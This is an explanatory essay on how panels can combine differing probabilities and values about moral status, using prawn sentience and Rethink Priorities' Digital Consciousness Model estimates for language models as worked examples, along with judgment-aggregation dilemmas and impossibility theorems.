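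The panel must also be able to reach a decision from a range of credences. Suppose stunning costs one unit and, if prawns are sentient, prevents suffering worth five, so that it is worth its cost for anyone whose credence is above 0.20. One decision rule discards an option only when every credence in the range favours another option. This rule discards neither option here, because Ada's credence favours stunning and Ben's and Cora's do not. Another rule compares the worst expected losses. Stunning loses one unit whatever the credence, while not stunning loses up to 0.60 × 5 = 3 units, so under this rule the panel should require stunning. But that conclusion rests on Ada's credence alone, and Ben and Cora might reasonably object that theirs had no effect.

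### Which rule suits moral status?

The policy in this example depends on which rule is used. The linear result of 24 per cent is above the 20 per cent at which stunning becomes worthwhile, and the geometric result of 11 per cent is below it. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two people, the linear, geometric and multiplicative results always fall on the same side of 50 per cent, so a pair who only wanted to know whether prawns are more likely sentient than not could use any of the three. A group that might act on a much smaller probability has to choose more carefully, because the rules can fall on different sides of a lower threshold, as they do here.

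Multiplicative pooling looks like the worst fit because evidence about prawns is mostly public. Ada and Cora could read all the same experiments and their probabilities might still not move much closer. A farmer who has handled prawns for thirty years may have private evidence that no study records, and Dietrich (2008) allows that such experience can be too complex to communicate. Usually, though, the panel can ask the farmer about it, which makes it shared evidence too.

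Published advice on whether to use linear or geometric pooling conflicts. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for people who interpret the same information differently. Tammet and colleagues show that linear pooling, or averaging, is exactly right when there are several rival interpretations and only one applies. Their example is a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim is 30 per cent likely on one reading and 80 per cent on the other, and the readings are equally likely, the claim is 55 per cent likely.

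Disagreements about sentience often resemble the Cambridge case. Ada may believe that an animal which trades off injury against reward probably has feelings, while Cora may believe that feeling requires a brain much more like a mammal's. If one of these theories is right and the panel cannot tell which, the panel should hedge by averaging the probabilities of sentience under each theory, weighted by how likely each theory is to be right. The comparison is imperfect because Ada's 0.60 presumably already allows for the chance that her theory is wrong, so it is not the probability that prawns are sentient if her theory is right.

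Geometric pooling does have an advantage. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that, under certain assumptions, it can reproduce the conclusions of an outside observer who treats the panel's credences as evidence and updates on them by Bayes' rule. If everyone started from the same opinion, linear pooling can do this only in trivial cases. But the observer would have to know how likely Ada was to say 0.60 if prawns are sentient, and how likely if they are not. Dietrich and List doubt that a group could agree on these likelihoods.

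The moral half of the question is whether sentience is enough for moral status. Here it is even harder to tell whose credence is accurate, and fair representation matters more. People are also often certain of their moral views. A strict Kantian might assign zero probability to the claim that sentience is enough, and geometric pooling would then set the group's probability to zero because of that one person.

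Linear pooling therefore seems the better default for moral status, provided the panel fixes the order of pooling and updating. It sometimes gives animals a lower probability than geometric pooling does. With credences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40, for example, linear pooling gives 76 per cent and geometric pooling 89. Linear pooling keeps the group's probability further from certainty when a minority disagrees, whichever side the minority is on. That is probably good when experts are so divided, but it would be a fault if the majority knew better.

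Any single number doesn't show how much people disagree. Three people who all put the probability of prawn sentience at 24 per cent have the same average as Ada, Ben and Cora, but those three people agree, and they would all move to 55 per cent if they learned of the experiment. A law that cited the prawn panel's average of 24 per cent would give the impression of a considered judgement, although nobody on the panel believes that figure.

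Dietrich and List distinguish two uses of a collective credence, which answers part of the complaint. In a consensus, people adopt the collective credence as their own, and some philosophers have modelled the discussion that leads to this as repeated averaging. In a compromise, people keep their own opinions and use the collective credence only when they act for the group. The 24 per cent is a compromise, and Cora can accept it as the basis for a rule much as a losing voter accepts an election result. If everyone agrees on the costs and benefits of a single decision, the group needs only the average to calculate the expected benefit. The spread of credences matters when the panel decides whether to pay for more research or how soon to review the rule, so it should publish the individual credences next to the average.

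## Should some people's estimates count for more?

Giving Ada, Ben and Cora equal weight looks odd if one of them has studied crustaceans for twenty years and the other two never have. The classic argument for equal weights goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

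Suppose three voters judge independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for larger groups and for cases where an assumption fails. The last column assumes a 30 per cent chance that everybody copies one source, which is right 60 per cent of the time, and a 70 per cent chance that they judge independently.

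| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60%, sometimes copying one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 87% |

When voters rely on a shared source, the majority cannot be right more than 88 per cent of the time, however many people vote. When each voter is right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. This could easily happen with moral status. People who judge by size or facial expression may be wrong about prawns more often than not, and Kate Bainbridge's carers all made the same mistake about her.

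Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the assumptions of independence and competence are hard to justify together, and that the supposed infallibility of huge groups rests on unjustified premises. Suppose a thousand people have read the same three studies of prawns. If the studies are misleading, most of the readers will be wrong together, so their errors are not independent. Independence is more plausible if we hold the evidence fixed, because the remaining errors are each reader's own. But if that evidence is misleading, a careful reader is probably wrong, and the assumption of competence fails.

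A similar problem affects numerical estimates. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts a group of J correlated ones is worth, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*: J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a hundred experts give about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and ten give about as much as 2.7. A ten-person panel on the moral status of prawns would therefore gain more from adding one person with different training than from adding ninety who learned the subject from the same textbooks.

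### The best weights for votes

Equal weights are also wasteful if some voters are known to be better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed how to weight votes so that the group is right as often as possible. They assumed independent votes and two answers that are equally likely beforehand. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) credits the rule to them and to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. If a person is right with probability p, that person's vote should have the weight

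w = log(p / (1 − p))

A specialist who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of log 9, or 2.20 in natural logarithms. An ordinary voter who is right 60 per cent of the time gets log 1.5, or 0.41, and five such voters together get 2.03. If the specialist disagrees with all five, the group should follow her. Her vote multiplies the odds that she is right by 9, and the other five votes divide them by 1.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 7.6, which leaves a 54 per cent chance that she is right. If a sixth ordinary voter also disagreed with her, the group should follow the majority. This calculation is multiplicative pooling applied to votes, with each person's track record in place of a stated credence.

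This group of six is right 90 per cent of the time if it weights its votes in this way, and 77 per cent of the time if it uses a simple majority and breaks ties with a coin toss. But if the specialist is actually no better than the others, following her lowers the group's accuracy from 68 to 60 per cent. If the group thinks she is equally likely to be right 90 or 60 per cent of the time, it should treat her accuracy as 75 per cent and count her vote as 2.7 ordinary ones. When nobody can tell who is better, everyone's expected accuracy is the same, so the same reasoning supports equal weights.

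Taken literally, the formula gives no weight to someone who is right half the time and negative weight to someone who is right less often, so that person's vote against stunning would count in favour of it. A society would hardly accept that, even if it could measure everyone's accuracy. *Aggregating binary judgments ranked by accuracy* (2021) studies rules for groups that know only how their members rank in accuracy. These rules never give a more accurate person less weight than a less accurate one, but a society would still need the ranking to use them.

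### Measuring competence without an answer key

Risk analysts often weight experts by testing them on questions with known answers. In Roger Cooke's method, experts state ranges for quantities that the analyst can check. A calibration score measures how well an expert's stated probabilities match how often the true values fall within those ranges. An information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by being vague. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

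An analyst could score experts on many facts about prawns, for example by asking how long prawns keep moving in ice water and comparing the answers with measurements. But nobody can score the experts on whether the prawns suffer during that time, because there is no agreed list of which animals can suffer to check their answers against.

Credentials are the easiest substitute to check. They show that a person knows the literature, but theories of consciousness contradict one another, and someone can know them all well and still accept the wrong one. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers disagreed about as widely as the public did, so counting only researchers would have left most of the disagreement in place. People with credentials in the study of digital minds may also have chosen the field because they already found such minds plausible.

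Peer ratings have a different weakness: they can reward agreement instead of careful work. Suppose each of three panel members divides ten points between the other two, and each tends to favour people with similar views. Ada gives 7 points to Ben and 3 to Cora, Ben gives 8 to Cora and 2 to Ada, and Cora gives 9 to Ben and 1 to Ada. Their shares of the thirty points give weights of 0.10 for Ada, 0.53 for Ben and 0.37 for Cora. These weights lower the panel's average credence in prawn sentience from 24 to 12 per cent, below the 20 per cent at which stunning was worth its cost, even though the panel has no new evidence about prawns. Peer ratings could still help if colleagues can recognise careful work by people they disagree with, but that ability would need testing.

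Accuracy on related questions is the most promising of the three. Panel members could forecast whether prawns will groom an injured antenna less after an anaesthetic, and the panel could give the best forecasters more weight. This weighting would be sensible for claims about behaviour, but Ada and Cora might forecast every experiment correctly and still disagree about sentience, because they hold different theories of what feeling requires.

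Experts' estimates of whether patients are aware can be partly checked, because some patients recover and can report whether they were. Experts who judged those patients accurately have shown some skill. But *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) warns that evidence calibrated on humans does not necessarily have the same strength when applied to systems with a radically different body and organisation. Similarly, skill at judging human patients may not carry over to judging prawns.

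### Weighting theories: the Digital Consciousness Model

A group can also put weights on theories without deciding which people are reliable. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, designed a model to do this for AI systems. It wanted users to be able to change the weights so that the result would not depend on the designers' own views. The first results appeared in January 2026 in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues). The model estimates the probability that a system is conscious in the broad sense of having subjective experience, so a high figure does not imply that the system feels pleasure or pain.

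It contains 13 "stances", each a view about what counts as evidence of consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a central store of information that many specialised processes can use. Others are informal. Under the "person-like" stance, for example, the evidence is traits that make talking to a system feel like talking to a person. Each stance gives weight to some of 20 general features, such as attention or self-modelling. Experts estimate the probabilities that a system has 206 more specific properties, called indicators, rather than rating the features directly.

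Every system starts with the same prior probability of one sixth, or odds of 1 to 5. Evidence then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, such as the factor of four in the earlier prawn experiment. When a stance gives a feature moderate support and the feature is moderately rare among unconscious systems, the ratio is about 2.4. That evidence alone would raise the odds to 2.4 to 5 and the probability to 0.32. The full calculation also allows for uncertainty about the indicators and the ratios, and produces one distribution of probabilities per stance. Shiller and colleagues combine these distributions by linear pooling, as one might combine different people's estimates.

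They ran the model on four systems. "2024 language models" means systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but not the later reasoning models. ELIZA is a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts. The figures are medians.

| System | Equal weights | Expert weights | Lowest stance | Highest stance | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 28 |
| Chickens | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 4.6 |
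| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.006 | – | 0.03 | 0.05 |

(The ratio for ELIZA looks generous, since a fall from one sixth to 0.006 implies about 0.03.)

The language models scored highest on cognitive complexity, which treats rich, interconnected processing as evidence of consciousness, and lowest on the biological analogy and a theory about electromagnetic fields. They scored higher than chickens on only two stances, cognitive complexity and person-like. Chickens scored highest on embodied agency, the goal-directed control of a body, and lowest on higher-order thought, which requires a system to represent its own mental states. On four of the 13 stances, the evidence raised the probability that the language models were conscious.

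The 0.08 for language models is the median of all the pooled results, so a minority of high values barely moves it. It is not the average of the stances' medians, which must be above 0.09 because one median is 0.57, three are above one sixth and the other nine are at least 0.02. The difference is small here, but it might affect a policy with a threshold of 10 per cent.

### How much depends on the choices

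Shiller and colleagues do not endorse 8 per cent as the chance that these language models were conscious, because the result depends heavily on the prior. They chose a prior of one sixth partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see. With the likelihood ratio of 0.43, someone who began at 1 per cent would end at about 0.4 per cent, someone at 50 per cent would end at 30, and someone at 90 per cent would end at about 80. These conversions are approximate because linear pooling gives different results depending on whether it is done before or after an update, so the overall ratio shifts with the prior.

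The comparisons are more robust, since varying the prior from 10 to 90 per cent did not change the order of the four systems or whether the evidence raised or lowered the estimate for each. Chickens scored well above the language models throughout. The 0.85 for humans is less strange than it looks, because the model leaves out what people know from their own experience. It estimates how likely a newly discovered species would be to be conscious if the indicators were all that anyone knew about it. With a prior of one half, the human figure rises to 0.95.

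The results also depend on the numbers that translate phrases such as "strong support" into likelihood ratios. When Shiller and colleagues reduced nine categories of strength to five, the results moved in the same directions but by much less. On global workspace theory, the result for humans dropped from about 0.80 to 0.40 and the result for chickens from about 0.57 to 0.30. The model also treats indicators as independent once the property they point to is fixed, so several signs of one underlying ability can count more than they should. The jury theorem has the same problem with voters. Grouping related indicators under shared properties limits this overcounting.

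The expert weights come from 13 specialists who rated the plausibility of each stance from 0 to 10. They disagreed widely. One expert's ratings alone would give the biological analogy a quarter of the total weight and the computational analogy, which looks for human-like information processing, none, while another's would give the computational analogy a sixth and the biological analogy none. Averaging the ratings cancels out most of this disagreement and gives every stance between 3 and 11 per cent of the weight, compared with 7.7 per cent under equal weights. This helps explain why the two columns of results are nearly identical, but weights can still matter. A person who accepted only one stance could put the language models anywhere from 0.02 to 0.57, depending on the stance.

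Giving the 13 stances equal weight also favours some theories over others. Two of the stances are versions of recurrent processing theory, which emphasises feedback loops, so that theory gets twice the weight of global workspace theory. Splitting a theory into more versions would increase its weight further.

Readers raised a deeper objection in the discussion under *Digital consciousness model results and key takeaways*, Rethink Priorities' summary of the work. One imagined asking seven-year-olds for the exponent in the law of gravity, which is −2. If 60 per cent chose −2, 20 per cent chose −20 and 20 per cent chose −200, the average would be −45.2, and the sensible conclusion would be that the children don't know. The reader also worried that a scale from 0 to 10 can't record the view of an expert who thinks a theory has one chance in a million. A member of the team replied that he had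 a favourite stance, and thought he had good reason for it, but hadn't tried to give it extra weight because the aim was a result that people with different views could accept. This is a fair defence of the figure as a compromise, but it gives much less reason to think the figure is accurate.

Nobody can check the accuracy of these estimates by comparing predictions with outcomes, so Shiller and colleagues look at whether the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA are sensible. Humans and ELIZA are good tests because almost nobody disputes that humans are conscious and ELIZA was not. Chickens are a weaker test because some of the included theories deny that they are conscious. A person who regards 0.47 as obviously too low for chickens already has a view about which theories are wrong. The chicken data also come from only two expert surveys, while the data for language models come from 16,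 ten of them partial.

### Later versions

According to a note that Shiller and colleagues added to their report, *The Economist* used the same model and indicators in August 2026 for an article on consciousness in language models, but with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. Any difference between the article's figures and January's could therefore come from the AI systems, the new data or the calibration.

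In September, Chandaria and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published a framework that builds on the model. Muñoz Morán worked on both. The framework replaces the 13 stances with five levels of description: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organism's self-maintenance, and its interaction with its surroundings. The weights are credences about which level matters for consciousness. The framework has 37 indicators across the levels, and evidence at one level also affects the probabilities at the others. The final figure is again a weighted average.

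Chandaria and colleagues invented sets of indicator readings for several systems to show how the framework behaves. An "optimist" and a "sceptic" read the evidence about current language models differently.

| Made-up example | Equal weights | 80% on behaviour and computation | 80% on organism and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, optimist's reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptic's reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
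| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |

These calculations are demonstrations, not evidence of how likely a language model is to be conscious. They separate two disagreements that a single credence combines, one about how to read the evidence and one about how much weight each level deserves. With equal weights, changing how someone reads the evidence changes the answer by a factor of about eighty. With the optimist's reading, changing only the weights changes it by a factor of eight. The optimist's result is almost exactly the total weight on behaviour and computation, 0.4 in one case and 0.8 in the other, so once the readings are fixed, the calculation returns little more than the user's prior opinion about which levels matter.

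The fly scored 0.913 in Chandaria and colleagues' model, while chickens scored below 0.50 in the Digital Consciousness Model. Few people, if any, think a fly is almost twice as likely to be conscious as a chicken. Chandaria and colleagues borrowed their labels for the strength of evidence from the Digital Consciousness Model but deliberately converted them into more extreme numbers, so a policy document should not present figures from the two models side by side as if they were on one scale.

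### Does knowing the facts earn extra weight on values?

Suppose Ada is the panel member who has studied crustaceans, and the others agree to give her half the weight on whether prawns are sentient. The panel's credence in sentience becomes 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.33. If the members keep equal weights on whether sentience suffices for protection, their credence that it does is 0.77, and the product of the two credences is 0.25. If Ada's extra weight also applied to this ethical question, the 0.77 would drop to 0.70 and the product to 0.23. That change is small but unjustified, because Ada's research gave her no special reason to doubt that sentience suffices for protection.

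Factual expertise could help indirectly. A person who knows what chronic pain does to an animal may better understand what is at stake. But she can tell the others, who can then revise their own views. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, people who knew how AI systems work also seemed about as likely as others to want society to protect the welfare of systems with subjective experience.

Moral philosophers have a better claim than biologists to extra weight on moral questions. If a moral credence is a forecast of which views would survive careful reflection, people who have reflected for longer might forecast better, since they have probably met more of the objections and noticed more of the inconsistencies. But we can't check their forecasts against known answers, and professional philosophers still disagree about whether sentience is enough. Their arguments deserve a hearing on their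 merits, and a panel can hear them without giving philosophers extra votes. Accuracy also isn't the only consideration, because everyone has to live under the rule. Someone who loses a vote because her values counted for less than a specialist's has a complaint that she would not have if she had lost because she knew less about prawn nerves. Birch calls this danger a "tyranny of expert values".

It is harder to separate facts from values in practice than in the example. One indicator in the Digital Consciousness Model is whether a system consistently prefers some activities to others, and Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that an expert's answer may depend on their theory of what a preference is. The plausibility of a stance is also partly a philosophical question, and they suggest that future weights could come from the US population or from decision-makers at AI companies. The public might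 judge mainly by intelligence and human-like conversation, and language models do well on both. The companies have a financial interest in the answer. A panel on prawns would have the same problem if animal charities or the farming industry supplied the weights.

Giving some people's estimates extra weight is easiest to defend for narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether prawns have nerve cells that respond to injury. For theories of consciousness, a panel would do better to include every view that well-informed people take seriously and publish the result under each view as well as the average. Ada's, Ben's and Cora's views should count equally on whether sentience is enough for protection.

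## Should people vote on the reasons or on the policy?

If a specialist's view may count for more on the facts but not on the ethics, a panel has to treat the two as separate questions. Separating them can change the outcome even when everyone has one equal vote. Suppose three other panel members, Dina, Emil and Fay, answer yes or no instead of stating probabilities. They agree that prawns deserve protection if and only if prawns are sentient and sentience is enough to deserve protection.

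| | Prawns are sentient | Sentience suffices for protection | Prawns deserve protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | yes | yes | yes |
| Emil | yes | no | no |
| Fay | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reason wins by two votes to one, but the conclusion that follows from them loses by the same margin. The majority verdicts are therefore inconsistent, even though each member's own views are consistent. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described the same pattern in courts. On a panel of three judges, two may find that there was a valid contract and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only one finds both and so holds the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this problem the discursive dilemma and point out that it can arise in any group that reasons from several claims to a conclusion.

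Switching from majority voting to another rule doesn't help much. List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can meet three conditions and always give the group complete and consistent answers that include everything they imply. Universal domain means the rule works for any combination of votes, as long as each voter's own answers meet the same standard. Anonymity means it makes no difference who cast which votes. Systematicity means the group's answer on each claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

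The proof for this panel starts with three claims that have exactly two supporters each: that prawns are sentient, that sentience is enough for protection, and that prawns do not deserve protection. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting all three, because the group would then hold that prawns aren't sentient, that sentience isn't enough for protection, and that prawns deserve protection anyway.

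A group can avoid contradictions only by giving something up. It could drop anonymity and let a chair decide whenever the votes conflict. Or it could accept only claims with large majorities, which would sometimes leave it without an answer. List and Pettit show that, with three claims, requiring a majority of more than two-thirds is enough to prevent contradictions. But no claim has that much support on Dina's panel, so the panel would reach no view on any of them, and the prawns could be treated in any way existing law allows.

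The dilemma also disappears if the panel can stand in a row so that, on every claim, the yes voters are all at one end and the no voters at the other. Majority voting is then consistent for any odd number of people. This would happen if Emil kept his views but Fay rejected both reasons, because the panel would then run from most to least favourable to prawns. Real opinions may line up better than those in the example, since people who are fond of animals might be more likely both to believe that animals have feelings and to care about them. Ada is a counterexample, because she has the highest credence in prawn sentience and the most doubts about whether it matters.

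### Two procedures

The remaining way out is to give up systematicity and treat some claims differently from others. In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on each reason separately and derives the conclusion from those votes, so Dina's panel would protect prawns. In a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the policy, so the panel would not protect them. In a 2007 paper on strategic voting, Dietrich and List connect the premise-based procedure with the deliberative ideal that a public decision should follow from publicly agreed reasons. They connect the conclusion-based procedure with a "minimal liberal" ideal, on which a society needs to agree only about what to do and people's reasons are a private matter.

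Voting on reasons makes it easier for a group to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Similarly, a legislature might find that prawns are sentient when it passes a labelling rule, and accept a year later, when it debates octopus farming, that sentience is enough for protection. If it then votes against protecting prawns, it contradicts its earlier judgments and can't give prawn farmers and animal charities the explanation it owes them.

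The premise-based procedure is also usually better at finding the right answer, if there is one. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, use Condorcet's jury theorem to show that it is clearly better when the aim is to be right for the right reasons. When the aim is only to be right, voting on the conclusion sometimes does better. The table illustrates both possibilities, assuming that voters judge the two reasons independently and equally accurately, and that all four combinations of true and false reasons are equally likely.

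| Voters | Each right about each reason | Premise-based: correct conclusion | Conclusion-based: correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% of the time | 71% | 73% |
| 3 | 80% of the time | 90% | 89% |
| 101 | 60% of the time | 98% | 75% |

Voting on the conclusion has a small advantage in the first row mostly because it leans towards no, which is the right answer three times out of four in this example. It leans that way because a voter supports protection only if they accept both reasons. The same tendency is much worse for the prawns in a large group. If both reasons are true, a voter who is right about each 60 per cent of the time supports protection only 36 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 such voters almost never will. A panel that always refused protection would do just as well as voting on the conclusion does in the last row.

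These figures rely on the jury theorem and share its weaknesses. They also assume that the ethical question has a correct answer, which some panel members may deny.

### The incentive to misreport

The main practical objection to the premise-based procedure is that it tempts people to vote against their own beliefs. Emil thinks prawns are sentient but opposes protecting them. If everyone votes honestly on the reasons, protection passes. If Emil votes no on sentience, that reason fails by two votes to one and he gets the policy he wants. Fay can get the same result by voting no on whether sentience suffices.

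Whether they will do this depends on what they care about. Dietrich and List distinguish reason-oriented voters, who want the group to reach the right view on each reason, from outcome-oriented voters, who care only about the decision. Reason-oriented voters gain nothing by lying. If everyone is outcome-oriented, Dietrich and List show that the two procedures lead to the same decision in equilibrium, because voters who oppose the policy will vote against whichever reasons they need to defeat. But a strategic vote on the reasons leaves an official finding that prawns are not sentient, although most of the panel's members believe that they are, and a court or ministry might rely on that finding in another case. A vote on the policy itself gives nobody a reason to lie and leaves no finding about sentience.

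Averaging people's probabilities still tempts them to misreport their beliefs. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) studies this among people who want the same outcomes and have the same attitude to risk, but differ in their beliefs. Even then, someone who is sure that the others are too sceptical can exaggerate to bring the average closer to what she thinks is true. For cases where people's values differ too, the paper reports a result by Bahel and Sprumont that the only rules that both respect unanimity and never reward misreporting let a single person decide in each possible state of the world.

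A panel can reduce the risk of skewed estimates by having scientists estimate the probability of sentience and having other people vote on the policy. Scientists who will not vote have less reason to skew their estimates than a member who already knows which policy she wants.

### Which claims count as reasons?

In a premise-based procedure, someone must also choose which reasons to vote on, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose the panel adds a third claim, that stunning would spare prawns any pain, and its members will support a stunning rule only if they accept all three claims. Dina accepts the first two but doubts that stunning works. Emil still denies that sentience suffices and Fay still denies that prawns are sentient, but both think stunning works. Each claim wins two to one, so the procedure requires stunning even though every member opposes the rule. List and Pettit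 give an example with the same structure, in which workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment.

List and Pettit add that whether a claim counts as a premise depends on people's background assumptions. Most philosophers would start by asking whether prawns are sentient and whether sentience is enough for moral status. But a fisherman may be surer that there is nothing wrong with boiling prawns than he is of any theory about sentience. He reasons from that judgement, so if someone persuades him that prawns are sentient, he will conclude that sentience isn't enough. If people vote only on the reasons, he can't vote on the judgement he trusts most.

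The case for voting separately on each reason is still good when a rule or statute has already fixed the reasons, as in the contract case. It is weaker when the list of reasons is open, because the person who drafts the questions can then influence the result. An official drafting them for a prawn panel could make protection less likely by splitting one condition into several that each need a majority, or more likely by adding agency as an alternative ground.

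### Averaging the reasons

The conflict is milder with probabilities. For Ada, Ben and Cora, it looks like this:

| | Prawns are sentient | Sentience suffices | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Cora | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

Averaging the final probabilities gives about 13 per cent. Averaging the probabilities for each reason first and then multiplying the averages gives 0.24 × 0.77, or about 18 per cent. A law that required precautions at 15 per cent would therefore apply to prawns only under the second procedure.

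The results differ because Ada combines the highest credence in sentience with the lowest credence that sentience suffices. If she and Ben swapped their credences that sentience suffices, the product of the averages would still be 18 per cent, but the average of the final probabilities would rise to 20 per cent. Unlike the product of the averages, the average of the final probabilities depends on which credences each person holds together.

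Ignoring it seems right in this case. If the panel averages its members' probabilities for every claim, its credence that sentience suffices is 77 per cent, but this falls to 0.13 / 0.24, or about 56 per cent, on the assumption that prawns are sentient. The panel would then treat the discovery that prawns are sentient as a reason to doubt that sentience matters, although each member regards the two questions as unrelated. This happens because linear pooling shifts weight to whoever predicted the discovery, so Ada would gain influence over the ethical question because she was right about the biological one.

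In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List (2014) call the alternative "premise-based pooling". They keep event-wise independence only for the premises, so the group's probability for each premise depends only on the members' probabilities for that premise. The group then works out the probabilities of all other claims from its probabilities for the premises.

The probabilities of the premises alone do not determine the probability that both are true. With 0.24 for sentience and 0.77 for sentience being enough for moral status, it could be anything from almost 0 to 0.24, depending on how the two premises are correlated. The 18 per cent figure assumes that they are independent. Dietrich and List suggest that a group could instead estimate the correlation, perhaps by pooling its members' estimates. This would be sensible for a panel whose members think, as Ada did in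 one version of the example, that sentience is less likely to confer moral status if it is very widespread.

Premise-based pooling can also rule out the proposal to weight people differently on facts and on values. Suppose the panel requires, in addition, that the group be certain of anything all its members are certain of, including combinations of premises. Dietrich and List prove that it must then treat all logically independent premises alike. If there are at least three such premises, it must take a weighted average of the members' probabilities, and each member's weight must be the same for every premise. Giving Ada half the weight on sentience and a third on the ethics breaks this rule.

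A panel that weights its members differently on each question can lose a certainty they all share. As an extreme case, suppose Ada is certain that prawns are sentient and that sentience does not suffice for moral status, while Ben and Cora are certain that prawns are not sentient and that sentience does suffice. All three are then certain that exactly one of the two claims is true. With the unequal weights, the panel gives a probability of 0.50 to prawns being sentient and 0.67 to sentience sufficing. These add up to 1.17, but they would have to add up to 1 if the panel were certain that exactly one claim is true.

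That is a minor drawback, since Ada and the other two agree about the combination only because they disagree about every part of it. Dietrich and List suggest that this kind of consensus may be spurious, and they consider a weaker condition that protects only agreement on the premises. If the premises are logically independent, this condition lets voters' weights differ from question to question. A panel can therefore give specialists more say on sentience, count everyone equally on the ethics, and multiply the results. Yes-or-no voting is less flexible, because when the premises are logically connected in certain ways, the analogous conditions allow only dictatorship by one voter.

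### Agreement for opposite reasons

In the example with three reasons, the premise-based procedure produced a decision in favor of stunning even though everyone on the panel opposed it. Unanimity isn't always a strong reason to accept a panel's conclusion, so this result may not be a decisive objection to the procedure.

Suppose Gita and Hugo must decide whether to permit an insect farm. Both assign a value of 0 to forbidding it. Gita puts the probability that the insects are sentient at 0.1. She thinks the farm would be terrible if they are and would bring a modest economic benefit if they are not. Hugo puts the probability at 0.9. He expects the insects to have pleasant lives if they are sentient, and thinks that otherwise the farm would just bother its neighbours with its smell.

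| | Probability of sentience | Value of farm if sentient | Value of farm if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.1 | −4 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Hugo | 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |
| Average of beliefs and values | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |

Both want to permit the farm. Yet combining the average of their probabilities with the average of their values gives a result against it. This would happen even if Gita's values, including her large −4, got very little weight. At a probability of 0.5, Hugo is indifferent and Gita is opposed, so any weight on her values makes the total negative.

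Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement of this kind spurious unanimity. His example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. Mongin uses the example against the Pareto principle, the rule that society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. He argues that an observer who judges on society's behalf needs reasons, that a bare preference is not a reason, and that the only reasons here point in opposite directions. The agreement therefore supports neither building the bridge nor leaving it unbuilt.

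Cases like this are easy to produce. Suppose two people disagree about which of two outcomes is better, and the first thinks some event more likely than not while the second thinks it less likely than not. A plan that delivers the first person's preferred outcome if the event happens and the second person's if it doesn't will please them both. Mongin shows that, in the standard model of choice under uncertainty, infinitely many such plans exist whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

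### The impossibility theorems

Spurious unanimity causes a much-discussed problem about combining beliefs and values. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group that forms its probabilities from its members' probabilities alone and its values from its members' values alone, then chooses the option with the highest expected value. They require the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. They prove that the group can meet these requirements only if its procedure for beliefs is dictatorial, meaning that it adopts one member's probabilities.

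Mongin published a related theorem in 1995 that doesn't assume separate procedures. It assumes only that the group, like each of its members, maximises expected value according to some probabilities and some values, and that it respects unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle). If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, one person must supply the group's probabilities or its values. With a stronger version of the Pareto principle, even that is impossible. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) describes a 1998 version in which one person supplies the probabilities and one person the values.

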